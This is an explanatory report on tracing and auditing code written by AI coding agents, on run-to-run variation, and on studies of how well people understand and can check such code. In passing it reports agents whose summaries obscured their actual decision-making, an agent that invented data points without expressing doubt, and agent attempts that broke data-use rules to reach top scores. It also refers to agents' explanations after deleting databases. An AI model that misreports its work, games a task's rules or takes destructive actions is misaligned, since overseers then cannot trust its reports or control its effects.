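Author: Dana Reyes <dana@shop.example>
Date:   Tue Dec 1 10:42:07 2026

    Add nightly clean-up of inactive customers
```

The commit also records the exact state of every file, so an auditor can see which lines changed. The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line. The author's name is weaker evidence, because it comes from a setting that people can change on their own computers. A cryptographic signature, or the login records of the site that hosts the code, links the change to a person more reliably. The commit message is the only place where a reason might be recorded, and this one doesn't explain why the script counts customers as inactive after two years.

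A database can log every statement it runs, along with the time and the account that sent it. PostgreSQL does this only if an administrator turns logging on. If the website, the analysts and an agent all use one account, the log doesn't show which of them sent a statement. The log also leaves out the question that led to the SQL. An auditor might find a query that ranks products by revenue without learning that the sales manager had asked for the "best-selling" product, meaning the one that sold the most units.

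An approval adds a second name to the record. A pull request shows which account accepted a change, and a stored Terraform plan shows what that person agreed to. Neither proves that the approver read what they approved, but if one person wrote the code and another approved it, an auditor can still question both.

### What an agent's change leaves behind

Now suppose Dana Reyes asks a coding agent for the script. The agent asks whether "inactive" means one year or two without an order, and Dana replies "go with the second". The agent's first version fails a test because it would delete a customer who registered yesterday. The agent adds a condition on the registration date, the test passes, and Dana commits the result.

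| Part of the work | Usually kept with the code? |
|---|---|
| The request, the question and the reply | No, they stay in Dana's conversation history |
| The first version of the script | No, the second version overwrites it |
| The test failure that led to the new condition | No, it stays in the agent's session file, if anywhere |
| The model | Sometimes its name, rarely the exact version |
| The final script | Yes, in Git |
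| The approval | Yes, if the project requires one |

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex save transcripts of their sessions, so *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in claiming that current agents leave no record of which test failure prompted which change. But a transcript on one programmer's laptop is of little use to a colleague who finds a strange line of code two years later.

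It can be impossible to find out later exactly which model was used. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the names of the models they tested, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to run and left no record of that choice.

An auditor who starts from the two-year limit in the script has no link back to Dana's reply. Running the request again may produce different code, and the agent's summary of its work may be wrong.

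### Tools that link code to requests

Committing after every edit would at least preserve the rejected versions. In *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers who program with AI. One had tried committing after every edit but found it "annoying" and often forgot. Several tools therefore record the history automatically.

*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a free add-on for a popular code editor. The add-on saves a hidden copy of the project just before and after each of the agent's edits, which separates the agent's changes from the programmer's. It then stores the agent's changes with the request that triggered them and the discussion that led up to that request. When the programmer commits, the add-on attaches a note to the commit pointing to this material. A colleague can later click on a line and read the conversation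 behind it.

Including the discussion matters because the final request is often uninformative. The rival tool PromptTrace links each line to a single prompt, which in Dana's case would be "go with the second". Git AI and Cursor Blame, also rivals, link to the entire session, even if the programmer used it for several jobs. With Claude Code and Codex, Tracybot includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. This would include the agent's question about one year or two, but not a decision from much earlier in the session.

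When a programmer edits a line the agent wrote, Tracybot compares the old and new text and still credits the agent if their similarity score is above 0.75. This works for formatting changes, but a small edit can also change what the code does. Tracybot may still credit the agent after the programmer changes one number in a long passage, even if that number determines which customers the script deletes.

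TraceCoder records the test failure behind each repair. Models write a program and its tests, and the system runs the tests. When a test fails and the model changes a piece of code, TraceCoder stores the test's name, the error message and the model's explanation in a database. It also keeps the old code, marked as disabled, so an auditor can reconstruct the file as it was after any round.

For this to work, each piece of code needs a label that stays the same when the code around it moves. Line numbers don't work because inserting a line at the top changes all of them. TraceCoder uses labels that sort alphabetically, and a new label can always fit between two existing ones. For instance, a piece inserted between 0 and 1 gets the label 0V, and no other label has to change.

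In Dana's script, TraceCoder could explain the condition on the registration date but not the two-year limit, which was in the first version and caused no test to fail. Tracybot could connect both to the conversation, but it would not connect the condition to the test that failed.

The evidence for Tracybot and EvoGraph is thin. Albu and colleagues showed Tracybot to a focus group of seven and then surveyed 24 people, 19 of whom had at most two years of professional experience. Twenty-one of the 24 gave it at least four points out of six for how clearly it represented the developer's intent, but they judged screenshots, and nobody in either group used the tool. Exarhakos and colleagues built EvoGraph, which displays prompts and code versions as a branching graph. Twenty people programmed with it and with an ordinary AI assistant, and reported that EvoGraph made it easier to track the AI's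 changes. None of these studies measured whether an auditor could answer a question faster or more accurately.

Alssadi and colleagues tested TraceCoder on 30 small, single-file Python programs, without outside users. In their main set-up, 18 programs passed their first tests without repair, and ten still had failures after the maximum of six rounds of repair. On average, 30% of the pieces of code were linked to a failure. Some of the AI-written tests had wrong expected answers, so the database can accurately record the reason for a line even when that reason was mistaken.

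The results also contain inconsistencies. Several programs that needed no repair rounds still have failures attached to a quarter of their code. In the paper's detailed example, 54% of a calculator program's lines change, but the results tables give 0% and 25% for the same program. Alssadi and colleagues call their examples "solely illustrative". TraceCoder is a plausible design, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a real project.

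### Do reviewers use the request when they have it?

Albu and colleagues justify storing prompts partly with an eye-tracking experiment. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, with the date and the prompt. In fact, people had written all the code before AI coding tools became available. Each passage appeared with the label for some reviewers and without it for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

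Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage of 25 lines, but made no meaningful difference for very short passages. Reviewers' eyes still jumped the same distance across the code, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. Many participants said they had been more careful with the AI's code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score whether people found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

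Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth to check whether the code did what it asked. Seven used it as documentation, reading it first to learn the code's purpose, and two did both. For example, the prompt for one labelled function asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, and the code performed one, but the function's description said Fahrenheit. A reviewer who has the prompt can tell that the description is wrong.

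Albu and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that practitioners reviewed labelled code differently. Their viewing times did differ, but 20 of the 32 practitioners said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. Every label also included the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing that AI wrote the code from the effect of seeing the request. Khojah, who also worked on Tracybot, recommends that tools show the prompt only when a reviewer asks for it. Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed developers who disagreed about the prompt's value. One thought the prompt history would show which sections deserved a closer look, while another didn't care how the author had prompted the AI if the code worked.

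### Running the same request again

If the record is missing, an auditor might try to recreate the code by giving the agent the same request. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build a web application, a shared notice board for teams, from the same detailed specification. The table compares identical runs of two Claude models.

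| | Claude Opus 4.6, seven runs | Claude Opus 4.7, six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | 10–17 | 14–19 |
| Lines of source code | 792–1,319 | 1,046–1,491 |
| Lines of styling code | 41–626 | 273–395 |
| Score for working features, out of 42 | 38–42 | 39–42 |

The newer model's styling code varied much less, but its other code was not clearly more uniform. When Mehta set Opus 4.7 to reason for longer, all six applications scored 42, but the number of files in each still ranged from 15 to 22. A model can therefore become reliable in what its programs do even though their code still differs.

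In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results change between identical runs. They ran six agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, at two settings for randomness. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, but results on individual tasks were much less predictable. One agent solved 34% of the tasks in an average run and 53% at least once in five attempts, but only 16% all five times.

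The models in that study are weaker than today's best. *EvoWeb* (2026), an October test in which agents repeatedly modify web applications, ran newer models three times each. Claude Fable 5's grades had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and runs with similar grades may still have produced different code.

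Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents try to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each of six combinations of agent and model made 52 attempts, scored by the chance that the program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. Within a typical combination, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Ten of the 312 attempts broke the rules about which data the program could use, including the seven with the highest scores. The researchers discovered this by tracing how data moved through the delivered code, which shows that the final code can reveal serious rule violations even without a record of the conversation.

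### Why identical requests diverge

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the variation to several layers of an agent. The best known is sampling, in which software picks each token (a word or part of one) at random according to the model's probabilities. Starting the random number generator from the same number reproduces the same choices if everything else stays the same.

Engineers can also turn sampling off by setting a value called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. This doesn't make agents fully repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero as with sampling on. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in some runs and failed in others.

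Rounding is part of the reason the same request can produce different results. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that providers process customers' requests in batches, and that batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on who else is using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first.

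A difference between runs might change an adjective in a chatbot's answer, but it might also lead an agent to open a different file, and everything the agent does next depends on what it finds there. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Databases, websites and the project's contents can also change between runs, and no model setting can prevent that.

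Operators are losing some of their control over how much a model's output varies. Mehta notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, and that Google advises against lowering it for Gemini 3 on reasoning tasks. However, an auditor can follow a stored session without running the model again, and that session can include what the agent read, wrote and received from each tool. Nobody expects a human programmer to write a script identically twice either. The variation becomes a problem for the record if a team keeps the request but not the code.

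### Summaries of the agent's work

Full session logs are long, so people often rely on the agent's summary. Idaho National Laboratory tried keeping both the logs and the summaries. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactor materials. Claude Code helped with one new test case and Codex with another.

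The laboratory's quality-assurance plan already required an independent human reviewer. The team added rules for agents in a file kept with the code. Every change had to come with a link to a description of its purpose, a statement of how much AI had contributed, and a log of the session. The second test case alone produced about 70 commits.

Bhave and colleagues report that AI-written summaries of the logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They give no examples or count, so this is a warning from experienced users rather than a measurement. They do describe other cases of unreliable output. When asked to read data points off a published graph, one agent ignored some and invented others without expressing any doubt, and the team had to do the work by hand. The other agent left a term out of an equation, and a human reviewer caught the error.

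The agents also overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so a record is unreliable if the agent has to save it. The team therefore recommends that a small program copy the log into the project automatically at every commit.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests on GitHub generally matched the code changes in meaning. But it used a similarity score, which measures whether a description and the code are about the same subject. "Deletes customers with no order for one year" would score well even if the script used two years. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that such errors matter more when no human has checked the description, because reviewers use it to learn what a change is for. The same caution applies to the explanations that agents gave after deleting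 databases.

### What the law requires

Albu and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act as a reason for companies to credit AI clearly. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products and a list of uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of electricity networks. Writing software is not on the list, so the logging duties don't apply to an ordinary coding agent.

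They also don't require a company to save the conversation in which an agent wrote a high-risk system. If an agent helps build a program that ranks job applicants, the program must log its own operation. The Act also requires the developer to document how it built the system, including its use of third-party tools, but the developer doesn't have to record every prompt. Under the original timetable, the logging duties for the listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties don't cover ordinary coding tools.

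Some industries have stricter rules about changes. NQA-1, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for nuclear facilities, contains about 150 requirements for software, with stricter controls where safety depends on it. Developers must formally document changes, and someone other than the originator must verify them. Bhave and colleagues count the person who directs a coding agent as the originator, so that person can't also be the independent reviewer. They follow the 2017 edition, which predates coding agents. They use session logs to meet its requirements for traceability and review, but another team might satisfy the standard differently.

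### Is a conversation better than a commit message?

A saved conversation could be a better record than programmers left before. Many commit messages are a few words long, and people write them after making the decisions. A conversation records the request, the options and the corrections as they happen.

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tested a version of this idea on 72 coding tasks from inside a company. Its system reads the conversation and the finished code and writes a specification. A second agent then rebuilds the change from the specification alone. The rebuilt code gets up to three points for passing tests, two for meeting a list of conditions and one for matching the original's overall intent.

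The average score was 5.06 out of 6, rising to 5.74 after the system revised its specifications, and these did better than the developers' own summaries. In one example, a developer had changed a tool that deletes leftover records. A rebuild from the specification scored 6, and one from the developer's summary scored 0.5. The specification stated that a failed attempt to read a record must not count as a failed deletion. The summary left this out, and the code rebuilt from it treated failed reads as failed deletions. That code also didn't compile, because the summary had not named a component it needed.

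The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developer, who wrote for reviewers who had the code and so had no reason to list such details. AfterVibe also uses the finished code, so the scores don't isolate what the conversation contributes. Rebuilding the code tests only whether a specification describes what the code does, so a specification could give the wrong reason for a change and still produce a perfect copy.

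A conversation may not include the reason for a decision. Dana's reply shows who chose two years, which the commit does not, but Dana never typed why. Tracybot can turn a conversation into a formal record of the decision, but it leaves the section on reasons blank for the developer to fill in. An auditor might learn more from one good sentence in a commit message than from the whole transcript.

Full logs also take up space. Bhave and colleagues found that they accumulated quickly, and suggest keeping recent ones complete and compressing or simplifying older ones. This saves storage but loses detail that an auditor may need years later. The benefits of using an agent can still outweigh this drawback. By the team's own uncontrolled comparison, a test case that would once have taken an experienced contributor four or five days took about six hours with an agent.

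Privacy is a harder problem, because a transcript can contain anything the agent read, including passwords and customers' details. Tracybot reduces the risk by sharing only snapshots of files that the programmer commits, but this doesn't help when a programmer pastes a customer's complaint into the conversation. Some people in Tracybot's survey worried that managers would use the records to monitor staff, and programmers who expect that may move their franker discussions elsewhere.

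Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, wants scientists to publish their complete transcripts, the model used for each prompt, and a log of every file change, including those made by hand. Other researchers could then look for misconceptions in the original prompts. This suits an astronomer working with public data, but a shop would have to remove customers' details from its transcripts before showing them to an auditor, who would then have to trust whoever removed them.

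## Do people understand code they asked for as well as code they wrote?

If the records don't include the reason for a line of code, an auditor can still ask the person who made the change. Dana Reyes may remember choosing two years for the clean-up script, and perhaps why. But Dana typed only a few sentences of English, and the agent wrote the script. Dana's answers will depend on how much people learn about code they requested but didn't write.

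Researchers have only recently begun to measure this. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) checked a review of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested people on their own code. Most researchers assumed that writing code was enough to understand it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faster but Not Wiser* that teachers have long treated a working program as evidence that a student understands it. That inference fails if a student can get a working program from an AI system without reading it.

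### Measuring comprehension

The experiments use several measures, and each depends on something besides comprehension.

| Measure | A question about Dana's script | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which table does the script check for recent activity? | Memory for details that may not matter |
| Explanation | Why does the script look at the registration date? | How clearly names and comments describe the code |
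| Prediction | Who would lose their account if somebody removed that condition? | How easily a reader can work out the answer on the spot |
| Planted errors | Somebody has swapped "before" and "after". Where? | Skill at spotting mistakes in any code |
| Extension | Make the script spare customers who are waiting for a refund. | General programming skill and the quality of the existing code |

Testing whether people can recall the code is easy, but it gives the weakest evidence of understanding, since a person can forget a function's name and still know what it does. Asking them to extend the code is closest to real work, but somebody who starts with a good program has an advantage over somebody who starts with a broken one, even if they understand their program less.

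### Who wrote the code?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets by hand. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

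Students in both groups typed their requests in English, so the experiment isolates the effect of who wrote the code. It doesn't compare English with a formal language as a way of giving instructions.

The agent users finished sooner and built more accurate games. Each student then answered up to twelve questions that another AI model had generated from their code. They could see only the snippets that appeared in the questions.

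| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the functions and other named parts that your code contains | 70% | 79% |
| Pick your own snippet from two that do the same thing | 59% | 96% |
| State the purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if a snippet changed | 74% | 75% |
| Average of the four types | 67% | 84% |

The differences on the first three types, but not on prediction, are statistically significant, which means chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large.

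The largest gap, in how well students recognised their own code, is the weakest evidence about comprehension. Agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the two snippets did the same thing, so a student could understand the program perfectly and still not know which version it contained. The gap on questions about the code's purpose matters more. One of those questions showed the function that redraws the board and asked what it was for. Agent users did just as well as the others on prediction, which an operator needs before approving a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved but not how its code worked.

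Agent users also had more code to understand, partly because they had completed more of the task. The files with their game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. Within the agent group, students with shorter files scored higher, so length may explain some of the gap between the groups. Success on the first task does not seem to explain the gap, since adjusting for it made little difference.

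### Adding features without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, a colour for each player and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The former agent users did better by an estimated 4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they had started with better games, and among students whose first games were equally good, the former agent users did worse.

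Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two effects. The agent users gained about 18 points from better starting code and lost about 20 from weaker comprehension.

This breakdown is less certain than the group scores. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable overall, but it doesn't make the students who built equally good games comparable. A chatbot user who matched an agent's work was probably a stronger or keener programmer than the average agent user. The researchers adjusted for students' scores on a web programming quiz taken beforehand, but this removes only part of the problem.

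The quiz results also illustrate why a working program is now poor evidence that someone understands the code. Among chatbot users, students with higher quiz scores built better games. Agent users showed no such pattern because nearly all of them built good games, but those with higher quiz scores still understood their code better.

### Searching for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues ran a crossover experiment, in which every participant works under every condition. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each received three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. For one task they wrote the program themselves, for another they produced it with the help of an AI chat, and for the third they only read the description. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests.

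The researchers then planted four errors in each of these programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical error replaced a plus with a minus or reversed a condition. Participants had not known this step was coming.

| | Self-written | Generated with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
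| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants therefore checked self-written code 20% faster than generated code and found 11% more errors in it. The researchers did not test either difference for significance, so these figures describe only the sample. They did test the combined measure in the last row, which was 22% lower for self-written code than for generated code. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.043, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the data are compatible with a reduction of 1% to 38%. The advantage of generated code over unseen code was much clearer, at 52% (p < 0.001). So people learn something about a program by asking for it, checking it and fitting it into a project.

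The practical difference between self-written and generated code was small. Out of four planted errors, people found an average of 3.5 in their own code and 3.2 in the generated code. Using the chat saved them about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to their search for errors. That trade is worthwhile unless a missed error does serious damage, such as deleting the wrong customers' records.

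Some of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in self-written programs, compared with 34% in generated ones. They looked for the errors the same day, so the advantage might be smaller after a few months, once they had forgotten both kinds of program.

The study used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small AI model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the researchers' own trials, its first attempt at one of the three tasks failed all ten times. Participants who had to work out what was wrong probably learned about the code by doing so, and a stronger model would have given them less reason to look. But Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model might also write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

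### What people remember two days later

In another experiment, described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 undergraduates complete three short exercises in C. They gave some students ChatGPT and the others Google search with its AI features turned off. Afterwards the students answered ten questions about the exercises and their solutions without seeing their code, and answered them again 48 hours later.

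| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz score straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz score after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. The researchers did not test the last two rows for significance; both come from a single question. Neither group's quiz scores fell much in two days, so the gap arose during the work, not from faster forgetting.

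Students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the exercises (16 minutes compared with 24), which Bergh and Vassar treat as a possible reason why these students remembered less. If that is right, an operator could recover some of the loss by spending part of the saved time reading the code. The students with ChatGPT seemed aware of how little they had written. They considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the other group.

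People who ask AI for code may lose track of the reasons behind it most of all. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes an experiment in which 69 people, including some professionals, each did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the code they had just produced. AI help reduced the odds of a correct answer by 42%, so somebody who would otherwise get 90% right would get about 84%. The reduction was significant only for open questions, such as why they had implemented something in a particular way. An auditor can usually read a script to find out what it does, but the reason for the two-year limit may exist only in Dana's memory.

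### Studies that found little difference

Two smaller experiments found no clear loss. Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first by themselves and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48% and 52%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.59).

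In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop, some using ChatGPT and others using ordinary web search. The students then had to add a login function without outside help. After each task, they sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about the details. Oertel and colleagues summarise the study as finding no major difference in comprehension between the two groups.

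With so few participants, both studies could have missed a moderate difference. They also concern a different situation, because other people had written most of the code in both projects. Even the students who worked without AI therefore lacked the benefit of having written it. Many professional programmers are in the same position, because they spend much of their time on code that colleagues wrote years ago.

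The order of the tasks makes Qiao and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Everyone used Copilot second, when familiarity with the application should have raised their scores and tiredness might have lowered them.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide differences between three types of developer. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made their changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers worked out a plan but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI, struggled without it and understood little. The distinction is useful, but the researchers based the types partly on the comprehension questionnaires, so we should expect the types to differ in comprehension.

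### Asking AI to explain the code

An operator who doesn't understand a program can ask an AI system to explain it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested whether this helps. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long, and could consult the chatbot Gemini for three of them. As they worked, a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more attention, so the delay measures mental workload.

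Students responded 13% more slowly while reading with Gemini than while reading without it, and 7% more slowly during the quiz that followed, when Gemini was no longer available. They did not notice, since they rated their effort about the same with and without it. Their quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 after reading with Gemini and 3.23 after reading without it.

About half the quizzes had perfect scores, so the code may have been too easy to reveal a benefit from AI explanations. White and colleagues accept this and do not conclude that the explanations are useless. Their workload result is more informative. Students with Gemini had to read both the code and the explanation, and judge whether the explanation was correct. About a quarter relied entirely on the explanation instead of the code, and one of them reported missing vital information as a result.

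A tool designed to explain code might do better than a general chatbot. *TARS* (2026) describes an assistant inside the code editor that tailors its explanations to the reader. In a test with 18 participants, people understood code faster and with less mental load. Professionals have not yet tried it on real projects.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Since 1992, programmers have used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that later results from releasing immature code quickly. Newer terms apply the metaphor to missing knowledge. Alakmeh and colleagues, for example, use "comprehension debt" for the gap that builds up when developers produce more code with AI than they understand.

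"Cognitive debt" has several meanings. Margaret-Anne Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its system. Oertel and colleagues apply it to one person who doesn't understand a system well enough for a particular task. Other researchers use it for a decline in people's mental engagement and skills, which is closer to deskilling. The distinction matters because a person can make up for missing knowledge of a script by reading it, but can only rebuild a skill through practice. Balepur and colleagues separate understanding one's own code from learning skills that carry over to other code. Shen and Tamkin tested that kind of learning with an unfamiliar programming library.

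The word "debt" also implies something that must be repaid later and may grow. Code that never needs more attention requires no repayment. When participants in the crossover experiment had to repay, it took them half a minute. The debt could plausibly be larger in a system that changes for years, but none of these experiments followed people for more than two days, and participants wrote small programs.

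Most of the participants were also students, who may have less practice than professionals at reading unfamiliar code. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, was small. Current agents write larger programs with fewer mistakes, so an operator has more code to understand and less need to look at it. That would probably widen the gap in comprehension, but the gap might matter less if the agent can find and fix errors that the operator can't. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that, shortly after finishing a small program, people know less about it if AI wrote it, though more than if they had never seen it. They don't show how large the difference is for a professional who has spent a year directing a current agent.

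### Professional practice

For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software developers, and watched another 14 build a small application with their own AI tools. In the survey, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. That share was 10% to 13% among people with up to seven years of programming experience and at least 50% among those with more.

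Midway through each observed session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Three who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two more had typed almost nothing but found it just as fast, because their teams had given the agent a file of instructions on how to organise and name things, and the agent had put everything where they expected.

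Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on authorship, deliberate reading or shared conventions, not on seniority. Their evidence on seniority is thin, since all three developers who could not find the code were juniors and only one junior found it quickly. The evidence for shared conventions is also thin because it comes from two people, but the idea is promising because it doesn't require the operator to write or read more code.

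### Habits that go with better comprehension

Several studies compared how people worked with AI to how well they understood the result. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts scored an average of 65% on the comprehension questions, while those who turned a requirement into technical instructions, such as which part of the page should display a message, scored 74%. But 25 of the 27 agent users pasted requirements at some point, so the two groups overlap heavily. Balepur and colleagues describe the students who pasted requirements as the lowest scorers, although in their own figures six students who asked the agent for explanations scored slightly lower, at 64%. Those six may have asked because they were already confused.

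How students accepted the agent's changes made a larger difference. Six students sometimes accepted changes automatically by sending their next request without reviewing the previous changes, and they averaged 62%. The seven who sometimes approved changes file by file averaged 78%, below the chatbot users' 84%. These seven had also done better on the earlier quiz, though the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

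Oertel and colleagues similarly found that participants took longer to find each planted error when more of their final program came directly from the AI, or when more of the wording in their prompts came directly from the task description. Searches were slowest when both were true.

Rereading the code seems to matter too. Qiao and colleagues divided their 15 students into two groups by comprehension score. When using Copilot, the higher-scoring group looked at the code right after changing it about 11 times on average, compared with twice for the lower-scoring group. The higher-scoring group also spent more of their time writing code (21%, compared with 11%) and much less reading Copilot's replies. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but earned only a third of the comprehension points.

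In the Bangladeshi survey, people who carefully read generated code tended to report accepting fewer bugs. The correlation was −0.53, where −1 means a perfect inverse relationship and 0 means none.

None of these studies told people which habits to use, so stronger programmers may both review more carefully and understand more. People who already understand the code will also find it easier to write a technical prompt. Still, the results from four groups agree, and the habits are easy to try. Dana could describe the condition on registration dates in technical terms, approve the agent's changes one file at a time, and change a line by hand to see what happens when the code runs on a copy of the data. Some of the developers Oertel and colleagues interviewed had already begun asking for less code at a time.

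People also sometimes choose not to look closely at the code. One developer told Latif and colleagues that he accepted code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens, and would fix any bugs later.

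## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Reading a script can make up for not having written it, but only if the operator can read code and recognise what is wrong with it. If people build and keep those skills by writing code, leaving the writing to an agent could gradually make them worse at checking its work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about people who run industrial plants. When engineers automate a process, they usually leave people to watch it and take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs. Manual skills fade without practice, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people recall most easily what they use often and learn what works by trying things and seeing the results. Watching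 is difficult too, since even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, so they could draw on skills that their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems also give people the least practice at stepping in, so they may need the most spending on training.

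Dana Reyes, who once wrote the shop's clean-up scripts and now approves the ones an agent writes, is in a similar position. But Dana gets daily practice at reading new code, whereas a plant supervisor may go weeks without seeing a fault. Dana can also spend an afternoon on a suspicious change and run it on a copy of the data. However, Dana no longer practises choosing a method, getting it wrong and working out why.

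### Never learned, lost or unused

People who worry about deskilling may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices never acquire the skill | A new analyst who has always used an agent can't see why a NOT IN condition deletes nobody | Teach people with and without AI, then test everyone without it |
| Experts lose the skill | Dana could have explained the NOT IN mistake in 2023 but can't now | Test the same people without AI before and after long use |
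| Experts keep the skill but stop using it | Dana could find the mistake but approves the change without reading it | Compare the errors people catch at work with those they catch when told to look |

The remedies also differ. The analyst needs teaching, and an expert who has lost the skill needs practice. An expert who still has the skill but has stopped using it may only need fewer changes to review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes a related distinction between skill decay, accepting AI output without checking it, and becoming less watchful while monitoring.

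### Learning a new library with AI

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

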